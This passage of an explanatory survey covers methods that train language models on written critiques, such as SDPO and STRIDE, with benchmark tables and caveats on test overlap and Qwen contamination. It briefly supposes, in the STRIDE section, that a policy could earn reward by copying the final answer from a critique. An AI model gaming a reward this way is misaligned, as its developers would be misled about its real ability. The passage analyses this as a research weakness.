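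As in Self Distillation, the update changes the probability of writing the revision from the original problem. *Policy shaping* also gives more weight to tokens that have low probability under the policy, because the policy would not have written those parts of the revision by itself.

The method depends on critiques that lead to correct revisions. After ordinary reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still failed all four attempts on 29% of its training problems. It solved 55% of these when given step-by-step critiques, but only 7% when told just that its solution was incorrect. Adding the correct final answer to that message did not help, perhaps because the model could not use it.

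The next table shows average accuracy on eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 53.2 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 63.8 |
| Dr. GRPO | 42.7 | 64.5 |
| Critique-GRPO, "incorrect" only | 44.6 | 66.0 |
| Critique-GRPO, with the correct answer | 45.3 | 66.3 |
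| Critique-GRPO, step-by-step critique | 47.1 | 68.3 |

Telling the smaller model only that its answer is "incorrect" gives nearly half of the gain over Dr. GRPO. This part comes from retrying and from how the method trains on the revisions, not from any explanation in the critique. The step-by-step critique accounts for the other 2.5 points. When Qwen3-8B wrote its own critiques, the average was still 68.1.

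Another experiment added the parts of the method one at a time. With step-by-step critiques and one randomly chosen revision, the average rose by only 0.6 points. Preferring correct revisions added 0.7, and policy shaping added 3.1. Critiques lead to useful revisions, but much of the value of those revisions depends on how strongly the update reinforces them. Timing also matters, as running GRPO first and then fine-tuning on revisions of the remaining failures reached only 43.2.

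The averages weight small tests as heavily as large ones, so a few problems can shift them noticeably. On Qwen2.5-7B, about four fifths of the 4.4-point lead over Dr. GRPO comes from AMC 2023 and AIME 2024, where Critique-GRPO solved 11 more of the 70 combined problems than Dr. GRPO. Most of the 3.1-point gain from policy shaping comes from solving seven more problems on AMC 2023.

In an independent comparison, Li, Li and colleagues (*MulFeRL*, 2026) trained the same base model on 4,000 maths problems with several methods and averaged five runs on the same eight tests.

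| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6 |
| Dr. GRPO | 40.0 |
| Feedback Modeling | 39.1 |
| Critique-GRPO | 42.8 |
| MulFeRL | 46.3 |

Critique-GRPO scored 45.5% on AMC 2023 in these runs, far below the 62.5% in its own paper. It still beat GRPO by about 3 points on average, and the gain was spread more evenly across the tests. Feedback Modeling did no better than GRPO. Li and colleagues had a stake in their own method and may have tuned the others less carefully, but the result suggests that Feedback Modeling's gains on maths depend on the model, the critic or the settings. The self-distillation method of Hübotter and colleagues, which trains on the token probabilities of a policy that has seen feedback, scored 38.8.

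MulFeRL also uses feedback only when every attempt fails. A feedback model then summarizes what went wrong across the group, and the policy tries again with this summary inside its reasoning. If some of the new attempts succeed, GRPO compares them with the failures. If all of them succeed, GRPO would again give no update, so MulFeRL pairs the new successes with the previous round's failures and trains the policy to make the successes more likely relative to the failures.

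MulFeRL makes these updates with the feedback still in the policy's context, unlike Self Distillation and Critique-GRPO. MulFeRL's gains without feedback at test time must therefore come from the kind of transfer that occurred on Binary Matrix but not on Knights and Knaves. MulFeRL differs from the other methods in several ways, so the comparison does not show which difference produced its lead.

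*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also extends Critique-GRPO to groups by using the policy's other attempts at a problem as feedback, alongside outside critiques.

### Asking for an answer that would earn praise

Luo and colleagues instead train a *feedback-conditional policy*, which takes a problem and a piece of feedback and writes an answer that would receive that feedback. During training, the feedback is what a reviewer wrote about the answer. At test time, the user makes up favorable feedback, such as "correct and clear", and puts it in the prompt to get an answer that deserves it.

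The training objective is simply to maximize log π(o | x, c), the log-probability of answer o given problem x and feedback c. With enough data, the policy approaches

π(o | x, c) ∝ π_ref(o | x) · p(c | x, o)

where π_ref is the original policy and p(c | x, o) is the probability that the reviewer gives feedback c to answer o. Suppose the original policy answers correctly 20% of the time, and the reviewer writes "correct and clear" about 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Among answers that receive this praise, the share of right ones is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04), or 82%. A policy that learned the relationship perfectly would therefore be right 82% of the time when the prompt contained the praise.

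Even bad answers are useful for training, because the policy learns to associate them with bad feedback. In a second stage, the policy writes new answers to prompts that contain praise, a reviewer comments on the answers, and the policy trains on each answer paired with the comments it received. If an answer is wrong, the policy learns to associate it with criticism rather than with the praise in the prompt.

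Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with written feedback from GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model. Average accuracy on five maths tests rose only from 27.0% to 28.8% after the first stage of training. It reached 38.7% after the second, but GRPO with numerical scores from the same reviewer reached 38.4%, so the written feedback gave no clear advantage over a scalar reward.

After the first stage, the policy had learned to use the feedback. It solved 68.5% of MATH-500 problems when the prompt contained praise, and 17.1% when the prompt called the answer incoherent and incomplete. This sensitivity can also cause problems. When the praise mentioned conciseness, the policy's answers kept getting shorter in the second stage and training became unstable, so the researchers removed comments about length. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models trained with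 critiques in their prompts may learn to follow critiques that are wrong.

The update contains no scalar reward, but the experiment still used scores. For the first stage, Luo and colleagues chose one right and one wrong answer to each training problem, discarding problems where the answers were all right or all wrong. They also used the reviewer's numerical scores to decide which comments counted as praise. A version for tasks without clear right answers would need another way to make these choices.

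### A critic that predicts what happens next

The methods so far depend on a critic that can judge a finished answer. An agent that deals with customers or uses software takes many actions before it succeeds or fails, and the effect of an early action may not be obvious for some time. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic to predict these effects in words.

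When a customer-service agent offers to exchange an item, the critic might predict that the customer will accept, but that the exchange will then break a company rule and the task will fail. The critic learns to make such predictions from a recorded action and what happened immediately afterwards. It predicts the rest of the conversation from that later point, combines this prediction with the recorded step, and learns to give the combined description from the earlier point. Repeating this passes information about the final result back through the conversation, one step at a time. Reinforcement learning has long used the same idea, called a *Bellman backup*, to estimate future rewards as numbers.

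The critic uses its prediction to write a critique of the action. The policy revises the action using the critique, and training then makes the policy more likely to produce the revised action when the prompt doesn't include the critique. A single language model fills all these roles under different prompts, so the system needs no outside critic, and the task's own rewards provide information about success.

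Hong and colleagues tested the method on simulated retail customer service, the game Twenty Questions and hard maths problems. They also tested a version that samples several actions and trains on the one the critic rates highest, without revising any of them. The table shows success rates as percentages for two model sizes.

| Method | Retail, 7B | Retail, 32B | Twenty Questions, 7B | Twenty Questions, 32B | Maths, 7B | Maths, 32B |
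|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of PPO and GRPO | 32 | 52 | 18.4 | 25.6 | 52.5 | 73.4 |
| Written critic, best sampled action | 29 | 51 | 24.2 | 31.4 | 56.4 | 71.2 |
| Written critic, revised action | 42 | 56 | 26.0 | 32.1 | 56.2 | 72.7 |

Hong and colleagues put the improvement over standard reinforcement learning at 30% on retail and Twenty Questions, but it is only about 8% on retail with the larger model. The method has no clear advantage in maths, where the agent's only action is its complete answer and there is no later conversation to predict.

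Another language model turned each written critique into a probability of success, which was then compared with the actual result. On retail tasks, the trained written critic explained 33% of the variation in results, up from 18% before training, while a critic trained to predict a number directly explained 41%. The written critic therefore predicted outcomes less accurately, but the policy could use its critiques to find better actions. On retail tasks with the smaller model, using the critic only to choose among sampled actions gave 29%, while revising the action after reading the critique gave 42%.

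## How can written feedback assign credit to single tokens?

Many methods that train on critiques have the policy write a second answer and then learn from it. *Self-Distillation Policy Optimization* (SDPO), by Hübotter and colleagues, instead puts the feedback into the prompt and has the policy rescore its original answer. Tokens get a positive advantage if the feedback makes them more likely and a negative one if it makes them less likely.

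### Rescoring an answer

On a coding problem, the policy writes eight programs and the environment runs them. For each program, the trainer builds a second prompt containing the problem, feedback and an instruction to solve the problem correctly. The feedback is a correct program from the same group of eight if there is one, and otherwise the error message or failed tests. The trainer places the original program after this prompt, as if the policy were writing it in response, and records the probability of every next token. In this role, the policy is called the *self-teacher*. It generates no new text, and rescoring existing text is much faster than writing it because the model can process all the tokens at once.

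Training moves the policy's probabilities without the feedback towards the self-teacher's probabilities with it. The loss is

L = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π(· | x, f, y_<t) )

where f is the feedback and y_<t is the answer up to token t. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q), measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The trainer treats the self-teacher's probabilities as fixed. Otherwise the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

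The gradient of this loss has the form of a policy gradient, so SDPO differs from GRPO only in the advantage:

GRPO: A = r − mean reward of the group

SDPO: Aₜ(v) = log [ π(v | x, f, y_<t) / π(v | x, y_<t) ]

At every position, SDPO computes a number for each token v that could have come next, rather than one number for the whole rollout. To save memory, the trainer uses only the 20 or 100 most likely tokens and treats the rest as a single token.

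In the earlier example of the sign error in 2x + 5 = 13, the feedback might be "you added 5 and should have subtracted it". The table shows how this feedback might change the probabilities of the next token after "2x = 13".

| Next token | Policy | Self-teacher | SDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus sign | 60% | 90% | +0.41 |
| Plus sign | 30% | 5% | −1.79 |
| Anything else | 10% | 5% | −0.69 |

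The update raises the minus sign's logit in proportion to 0.46 and lowers the plus sign's in proportion to 0.43. The minus sign gains here because the feedback points to it, whereas under GRPO it gained only because the policy already gave it a high probability. GRPO also penalizes the later division of 18 by 2 along with the error, but here that step gets an advantage of zero if the feedback leaves the probability of the 9 unchanged.

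Hübotter and colleagues give an example from Qwen3-8B. The prompt asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes "return list(range(1, n + 1))". Python's range stops just before its second argument, so this list includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." When the model rescores its answer with this feedback, without having seen a corrected program, the log-ratio stays near zero for most tokens and turns negative where the range has to change.

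The example shows clearly where the credit goes, but it is odd to train on. Most people would expect "all numbers from 1 to n" to include n, so the feedback adds a requirement that wasn't in the question. SDPO trains the policy on whatever the feedback implies, right or wrong, so it would teach the policy to leave out n the next time it sees the same question.

### Learning from a stronger teacher

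SDPO adapts an older method, *on-policy distillation*, in which a student model writes an answer and a larger teacher model scores it by supplying its own next-token probabilities at every position. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of self-distillation (Robert and Qader, 2026), a student that only imitates a teacher's solutions learns to continue correct reasoning, but does poorly after its first mistake because it was never trained to continue from one. When the student writes the answer itself, the teacher also supplies probabilities for the positions after a mistake.

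With a larger teacher, the loss looks the same as SDPO's, but the teacher contributes abilities that the student lacks. A self-teacher has the same abilities as the student and differs only in having more information. Using one avoids running a second, larger model and works even when no stronger model exists, but what the student learns from it depends on what the feedback contains and how well the model can interpret it.

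### Results on code, science and very hard problems

The main experiment used LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming-contest problems published between February and May 2025. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of them before training. After 80 training steps, SDPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 41.2%, a difference of about ten problems. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated programs.

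Hübotter and colleagues also tested SDPO on tasks where the environment returns only right or wrong, using science questions in four subjects and a task that requires calling software tools. In this setting, the self-teacher is given a correct answer from the same group of rollouts. GRPO has access to the same answers and rewards, so any gain must come from using them better. If every rollout in the group fails, there is no correct answer to give it.

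Across two models and five tasks, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6% after up to five hours of training. Most of SDPO's lead comes from one case, chemistry with the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3, where SDPO scored 80.0% and GRPO 56.7%. When the researchers tuned the settings separately for each task, GRPO's score in that case rose to 67.7%. SDPO scored lower than GRPO on biology with both models, and on tool use with Olmo 3.

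In a third experiment, the model trained on one problem at a time, with the goal of solving it once. Written feedback should matter most here, because a right-or-wrong reward gives no direction until the first success. On nine very hard problems, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs. Repeated sampling from the unchanged model succeeded in 41.5%, and a conversation that kept earlier feedback in the prompt succeeded in 35.6%. SDPO was the only method to solve one of the problems, which it did after 321 attempts.

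The self-teacher could not solve most of these problems either, scoring exactly 0% on them when it wrote a fresh answer after reading the feedback once. Its token scores still helped the policy improve step by step until it found a solution.

Hübotter and colleagues describe a threefold reduction in attempts with SDPO, but that figure is for reaching a 22% chance of success. The average saving is smaller, with SDPO needing 1,739 attempts and repeated sampling 2,180 if each unsolved run counts as 2,750. On eight of the 19 hard problems, repeated sampling needed fewer attempts on average.

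### Training and testing on the same problems

The coding result has a serious weakness because the self-teacher could see the expected outputs for many of the tests used in the final score. Hübotter and colleagues trained and evaluated on the same 131 problems. A random half of each problem's tests provided feedback during training, and all of the tests counted toward the final score. When a program gave a wrong answer, the feedback included the input, the program's output and the expected output.

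Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, repeated the experiment with half of the problems kept out of training. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen3-8B solved, averaged over four runs.

| Tested on | Before training | SDPO, 80 steps | GRPO, 80 steps | SDPO, 200 steps | GRPO, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems, tests used in training | 25.8 | 48.6 | 43.8 | 48.9 | 50.9 |
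| Training problems, other tests | 25.6 | 44.1 | 41.2 | 44.0 | 46.2 |
| New problems | 30.6 | 30.1 | 33.3 | 28.1 | 34.3 |

The first two rows reproduce the original result at 80 steps. Most of SDPO's gain in those rows carried over to tests it had never seen, so it did not just memorize expected outputs. But it improved only on the problems it was trained on. On new problems, its score fell by 2.5 points while GRPO's rose by 3.7. The pattern was the same with Qwen3-14B (−0.5 and +4.9) and stronger with Olmo 3 (−9.9 and +2.6). With longer training, GRPO overtook SDPO even on the training problems for both Qwen models.

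About 65 training problems is far fewer than a normal run would use, so some overfitting is unsurprising. But GRPO used the same problems and still improved on new ones. The original paper's comparison with Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 40.5% on the public leaderboard, also means little, because SDPO's model had trained on each problem many times.

This objection does not apply to the experiment on single hard problems, where solving the training problem is the whole aim.

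### Content or density?

SDPO updates the model using text that GRPO discards, and it also assigns credit to individual tokens. To separate the effects of these two changes, Hübotter and colleagues compared three versions with progressively coarser credit. The first used an advantage for each of many possible tokens at each position, the second used only the most likely token, and the third averaged all the advantages in an answer into a single number that every token shared, as in GRPO.

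The version with the finest-grained credit did best. The averaged version did worst of the variants but still clearly beat GRPO. Finer credit therefore helps, but it accounts for only part of the gain over GRPO.

The averaged version gives each answer a scalar. It works better than an ordinary outcome reward because the model computes it after reading the feedback, so two failed programs can get different values. One number per rollout is evidently sometimes enough, and GRPO does worse here partly because its number is less informative. Some of the improvement may also come from groups in which every program fails, where GRPO's advantages are all zero and the averaged ones are not.

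A second ablation varied the self-teacher's input. Its results are for 60 training steps, so they are not directly comparable with the 48.8% and 41.2% above.

| Feedback in the prompt | Self-teacher's accuracy before training | Policy's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Error messages and failed tests | 32.5 | 39.9 |
| The model's own correct solution | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| Both | 42.5 | 48.3 |
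| Both, plus the original attempt | 39.3 | 44.5 |

Error messages alone were the least useful, and these results don't show that they would beat GRPO. Adding them to the model's own solutions raised the trained policy's accuracy by 5.7 points but barely changed the self-teacher's. The prompt template may explain why, since it includes the error message only if no program in the group was correct. If the ablation used the same rule, the messages made a difference only on problems where the whole group had failed. The self-teacher rarely solves such problems even with help, but its scores still guide the policy's updates.

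Showing the self-teacher the original attempt made things worse. The self-teacher repeated the attempt's result 30% of the time when shown the attempt and 10% of the time without it, and the trained policy became less varied.

Both ablations used the same 131 problems for training and testing, so they show which ingredients speed up learning on problems the model has trained on. It is unknown whether the ingredients would rank in the same order on new problems.

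### Weak models and moving teachers

Self-distillation needs a model that can infer what went wrong from the feedback. In the Qwen3 family, SDPO's lead over GRPO was small for the smallest models and grew with model size. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, an older and weaker model, SDPO did worse than GRPO. Mixing the advantages computed by the two methods, with a weight of 0.9 on GRPO's, clearly helped the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the 8-billion-parameter one.

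The self-teacher also changes during training, because it is the same network as the policy. When nothing limited this change, training eventually diverged, and its best accuracy was 36.1%. Freezing the self-teacher at its initial state gave 48.8%. Letting it change slowly was slightly better, with 49.3% for a moving average of the policy's parameters and 50.6% for a blend with the initial self-teacher. Most of the benefit therefore came from preventing fast change.

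### What the self-teacher rewards

GRPO's advantage comes from the reward, so on average its update raises the chance of a correct answer. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO's advantage is biased in this respect. The policy learns to write text to which the self-teacher assigns high probability, and that text may not be correct.

Adhinarta and colleagues work out what an unbiased self-teacher would look like. For a reward R of 0 or 1, it would be

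π*(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · exp(R(y) / β)

where β is a positive constant. This ideal teacher multiplies the probability of every right answer by the same factor and leaves the relative probabilities among right answers, and among wrong ones, as they were. They prove that distilling from it moves the policy in exactly the direction of the policy gradient. A real self-teacher that has just read one solution behaves differently, because it favors answers that resemble that solution over equally correct ones that do not.

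In information theory, the log-ratio in SDPO's advantage is called the *pointwise mutual information* between a token and the feedback. If the two sets of probabilities are consistent with each other, its average is the ordinary mutual information. A token therefore gets credit for being easier to predict with the feedback than without it. According to Robert and Qader, when the feedback is a full solution, connecting words and facts from the solution score well, while "wait" and "maybe" score badly, because someone who knows the answer has no reason to hesitate. The policy does not know the answer at test time and may need to hesitate.

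To measure the bias, Adhinarta and colleagues compared each method's gradient on training problems with GRPO's gradient on new problems. A cosine similarity above zero means that a small enough step would raise the reward on the new problems. For Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench, the similarity was +0.12 for GRPO and −0.17 for SDPO. SDPO's gradients hardly varied between random seeds, while GRPO's varied a great deal. SDPO gave the steady signal expected of dense feedback, but for this model a small step along its gradient would lower the reward on new problems.

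This measure applies only to the first small step. In the same study, a related method had negative similarity on every Qwen model it trained but still raised accuracy considerably, so a bad initial direction does not determine the final result of a run.

A trainer can also use extra information without this bias. *Le Critique* (2026) gives the information to a value model, which uses it only to predict the expected reward, making the prediction a better baseline. A perfectly fitted value model leaves the policy gradient unbiased. Unlike self-distillation, this method cannot use a critique of the finished answer, because a baseline must not depend on what the policy went on to write.

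### When shorter reasoning is worse

On the science and tool tasks, SDPO's answers were about a third as long as GRPO's. Hübotter and colleagues regard this as more efficient reasoning. In one chemistry example, the GRPO-trained model wrote 5,549 tokens, including "Wait" 25 times and a comment that it was going in circles, and chose the wrong option. The SDPO-trained model chose the right one in 764 tokens.

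In mathematics, the same shortening can do harm. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, first measured how a solution in the prompt changes a model's reasoning. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 100 problems that it sometimes solved. When the prompt contained only the problem, the model wrote an average of 13,054 tokens, including about 183 words such as "wait", "hmm" and "perhaps". When the prompt also contained a full solution, it averaged 1,873 tokens and about nine such words.

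They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers of each type. Training on the long answers lowered its score on AIME 2024 from 54.8% to 51.0%, while training on the short ones lowered it to 20.2%. The short answers were easy to write only because the solution was in the prompt, and imitating them taught the model to skip work it still needed to do.

SDPO had a similar effect. The model's AIME 2024 score fell by about 40% after SDPO training on about 14,000 different maths problems, with full solutions as feedback, while GRPO raised it slightly. Showing the self-teacher only the final write-up of each solution, without the reasoning behind it, reduced the damage but did not remove it. Letting the self-teacher change slowly made the damage worse, contrary to what Hübotter and colleagues found on code. Kim and colleagues suggest that a more confident policy becomes a more confident self-teacher,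 which then makes the policy more confident still.

To test whether the missing words were a cause or only a symptom, they ran GRPO with a penalty on ten words that express uncertainty. Answers became shorter and less accurate, though not by as much as under SDPO. This is good evidence that suppressing doubt causes some of the harm. Suppression cannot explain all of the harm, however, and a list of ten words is a crude proxy for doubt.

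Kim and colleagues attribute the fact that brevity helps in chemistry but hurts in maths to the variety of the problems. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions but only six main types, so a model can learn a short routine for each. When they varied the number of maths problems, SDPO learned quickly with up to 128 but fell behind GRPO on the training problems at 512. On unseen tests, SDPO still scored lower than the untrained model even after training on the full set.

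The results of Adhinarta and colleagues fit this explanation. They trained Qwen3-8B on one science subject at a time and tested it on the other subjects and on tool use. SDPO lowered average accuracy on those other tasks by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it by about 1. Part of this difference may come from the learning rates. The study followed the settings of Hübotter and colleagues, which give SDPO a learning rate ten times that of the default version of GRPO on these tasks. Hübotter and colleagues found slightly less forgetting with SDPO than with GRPO after training on code, where SDPO's learning rate was lower.

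### Does the self-teacher use what it reads?

*On-Policy Self-Distillation* (OPSD), which Zhao and colleagues proposed at about the same time as SDPO, gives the self-teacher a reference solution to each maths problem. In their experiments with Qwen3 models, the self-teacher also had thinking mode on, which makes the model think at length before answering, while the policy had it off.

Adhinarta and colleagues varied the two separately. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on three maths competitions after training, with thinking off. Accuracy before training was 19.3%.

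| Solution in the self-teacher's prompt | Self-teacher thinking on | Self-teacher thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| The right one | 33.1 | 19.5 |
| One for a different problem | 33.2 | 19.1 |
| None | 44.6 | 20.4 |

The solution made no useful difference. The policy improved because it learned to think at length, and it learned this best from a self-teacher that was not given a solution. With the smallest model, having some solution in the prompt was better than having none, but a solution to a different problem worked slightly better than the matching one. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) similarly gives the self-teacher a worked example from another problem and, according to Adhinarta and colleagues, reaches the same conclusion.

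A dense signal can thus produce large gains unrelated to the information that was supposed to produce them. A fair test of written feedback needs a control in which the text is missing or comes from another problem. The finding does not carry over directly to SDPO on code, where the feedback is about the policy's own program and the content of the feedback did affect the results.

### Combining rewards and self-distillation

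If rewards are reliable but coarse, and self-distillation is precise but biased, a trainer might use each where it works best. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing*, send failed rollouts that have feedback to SDPO and all other rollouts to GRPO. As the policy improves, fewer rollouts fail, so GRPO handles a growing share of them.

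In the SRPO paper's experiments, SDPO kept most of its benefit when applied only to failed rollouts, but lowered accuracy and made training unstable when applied only to correct ones. The paper's explanation for the harm is that pushing one correct solution towards another forces an arbitrary choice between equally good answers. The self-teacher's predictions also became less certain as training went on, so SRPO gives less weight to tokens where the self-teacher's entropy is high.

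The next table shows Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on the same five science and tool tasks, taking the best result within each training time.

| Method | 1 hour | 5 hours | 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 61.8 | 72.5 | 74.0 |
| SDPO | 64.8 | 71.1 | 71.1 |
| SRPO | 66.9 | 75.5 | 77.4 |

SDPO was ahead of GRPO after one hour but stopped improving within five hours. Each figure in the table is the best so far, so the table does not show the later collapse that Li and colleagues saw in some runs. Unlike in the original experiments with this model, GRPO was already ahead of SDPO at five hours, mainly because it did much better on biology. The tests cover only the subjects the model trained on, so they do not show whether routing prevents the losses on other subjects.

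*I-SDPO* (2026) argues that self-distillation is worth its bias mainly when every rollout in a group fails, because once some succeed, the rewards give a better direction. The method averaged 70.3% on the four science subjects, about 4 points more than either SDPO or SRPO and nearly 14 more than GRPO.

*Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) does almost the reverse, distilling only on rollouts with positive advantage. It also beats GRPO on all its benchmarks. Both methods reduce the weight of distillation over time, which fits the evidence that self-distillation is most useful early.

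### Critiques of the policy's own steps

Most of the harmful results come from self-teachers that read a complete solution. A critique of the policy's own answer could do less harm, because the self-teacher would be less likely to change steps that were already right.

*The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) tests this with a critic model that copies the correct steps of a maths solution word for word and rewrites only the wrong ones, in the policy's own style. Robert and Qader report that self-distillation from this text scored 5.3 points higher than self-distillation from a reference solution, and 16.1 points higher than GRPO. The reference solution changed the self-teacher's probabilities at every token, even in correct steps, while the critic's version changed them mostly where the reasoning failed. The method needs a capable critic, and a rewritten step shows how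 to fix an error as well as where it is, so the gain does not come only from locating errors more precisely.

*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) uses the critique to train only part of the answer. The critic reads the problem, the failed answer and a verified derivation, and quotes the sentence where the answer goes wrong. The self-teacher then rescores the answer with the critique in its prompt, but its scores count only for the quoted sentence and the 50 tokens after it. On tests outside the training domain, adding this to GRPO raised scores by 5.5 points, about as much as the 5.8 points from a self-teacher with the derivation in its prompt. Adding the critique to the derivation-based method raised scores by a further 3.9 points, so the two signals were partly complementary.

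When the policy wrote the critiques itself, the further gain was 2.6 points instead of the 3.9 achieved with GPT-5 mini, a stronger model. The policy's quotations matched a sentence in the answer 82% of the time, compared with 96% for GPT-5 mini's. Most of the gain therefore did not require a stronger model, though both critics could compare the answer with the verified derivation.

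## Can a critique of the first wrong step open up problems the model always fails?

Once a verifier has found an error, the policy can rewrite the solution from the faulty step onward. STRIDE, the method of Zhang and colleagues, does this on problems where every attempt fails. It adds the verifier's critique to the policy's prompt and rewards the policy only if its new final answer is right.

### STRIDE's training cycle

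STRIDE trains two language models in turn, a policy and a verifier. The policy trains by ordinary GRPO, with an outcome reward and five rollouts per problem. As in TANGO, the verifier comments on each step and marks it, but learns only from whether its verdict on the whole solution is right.

Each cycle has nine policy updates, three verifier updates and one round of restarts, so a run of 200 policy updates includes only about 20 rounds of restarts.

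For the restarts, the trainer selects problems where all five attempts failed and the verifier also judged the solution wrong. Call the first step that the verifier marked incorrect t*. The trainer builds one prompt for every step t from 1 to t*, with the form

(x, z₁, v₁, …, zₜ₋₁, vₜ₋₁, instruction)

Here x is the problem, z₁ is the first step of the failed solution and v₁ is the verifier's comment on that step. At t*, the prompt also includes the faulty step and its critique, with an instruction to correct the step and continue. At earlier steps, the instruction is only to continue. The policy writes a group of continuations for each prompt, and GRPO compares them by their final answers.

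Zhang and colleagues include the earlier steps because the verifier may flag an error too late, and because a valid but awkward early step can make a later mistake more likely. Only one of the t* prompts therefore contains the critique of the error, and the others contain comments only on steps the verifier approved. The prompt for t = 1 contains no steps or comments, so using it amounts to a fresh attempt with a different instruction.

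### Restarting a failed solution

One of the paper's examples is the equation 2^(2x) − 5(2^x) + 4 = 0. The policy substitutes u = 2^x and gets u² − 5u + 4 = 0, which the verifier marks correct. The policy then factors this as (u − 4)(u + 1) = 0. The verifier marks this second step incorrect, writes that both factors need a minus sign, and gives the right factoring, (u − 4)(u − 1) = 0.

When the policy restarts from the second step, it writes the corrected factoring and finds x = 2 and x = 0. When it restarts from the first, it factors the original equation directly as (2^x − 4)(2^x − 1) = 0 and finds the same answers. This is the same factoring without substituting u for 2^x, though Zhang and colleagues call it a structurally different path.

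In another example, the restart does find a new route. To solve (x − 1)² + (x + 3)² = 20, the policy expands the brackets, applies the quadratic formula and wrongly simplifies √24 to 2√5. When it restarts from the first step, it substitutes m = x + 1. The equation becomes 2m² + 8 = 20, which can be solved without the quadratic formula.

In both examples, the critique reveals the correction, and the second includes the final answer, x = −1 ± √6. A policy could earn the reward by copying that answer. The update would then make copying from critiques more likely, which doesn't help on a first attempt, when there is no critique to copy. Zhang and colleagues describe no filter for such critiques and do not report how common they are. Both equations are also routine school algebra, so they are better illustrations of the method than of a breakthrough on a very hard problem.

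### Results on two model families

The table shows average accuracy on five maths tests, on the first attempt and with no critique, after 200 policy updates.

| Policy | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | TANGO | STRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 25.8 | 37.0 | 46.1 | 51.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.5 | 32.3 | 33.5 | 36.0 |

The averages varied by about 2 points between runs, so STRIDE's lead over TANGO is fairly convincing for Qwen and weak for Llama. For both models, about four fifths of the lead comes from small tests. With STRIDE, the Llama policy solved three more of the 60 AIME problems than with TANGO, and the Qwen policy solved seven more of the 100 AIME and AMC problems. On the larger MATH-500 test, STRIDE beat TANGO by 84.6% to 81.4% with Qwen and by 70.4% to 69.2% with Llama. TANGO reached an average of 49.5% with Qwen after 300 updates, so part of STRIDE's lead at 200 updates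 may come from learning faster.

Extra computation does not explain STRIDE's lead over GRPO. STRIDE took about 40 hours on eight GPUs, and GRPO took 32. When Zhang and colleagues gave GRPO 40 hours as well, it scored 74.4% on MATH-500 with more updates and 75.2% with larger batches, compared with 74.6% originally. Sampling 16 solutions from the GRPO policy and choosing one with a process reward model scored 79.6%, below STRIDE's score with a single solution.

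The paper identifies the starting policy as Qwen2.5-Math-7B in the text but as Qwen2.5-7B in the results table. The table's scores for the starting model, GRPO and TANGO are identical to those in *RL Tango*, which used Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the policy. The policy was therefore almost certainly the maths model, which makes the gains harder to interpret.

### Why gains on Qwen maths models need care

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with true rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate that followed, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with such rewards, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on AIME 2025.

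Researchers still disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, GRPO's limit on the size of each update. Clipping can strengthen a model's existing habits, such as Qwen's habit of reasoning in the style of computer code, even when the reward is uninformative. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) emphasizes the prompt instead. It reports training an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings were accompanied by an instruction to solve a maths problem.

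Another explanation is that the test problems were in Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

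STRIDE's lead could still be real. GRPO, TANGO and STRIDE all started from the same model. Memorized maths answers also cannot explain why STRIDE did better on four tests outside maths, where it averaged 64.9%, against 61.1% for TANGO and 57.6% for GRPO. But the methods may differ in how well they bring out abilities Qwen already has. On the maths tests, STRIDE led GRPO by 14.1 points with Qwen but only 3.7 with Llama.

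Llama also served as its own verifier, so the Llama policy may have gained less because its critiques were worse. *RL Tango* reports that the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 5.1 out of 100 on ProcessBench, which tests whether models can find errors in solutions, while the corresponding Qwen2.5-7B model scored 32.6.

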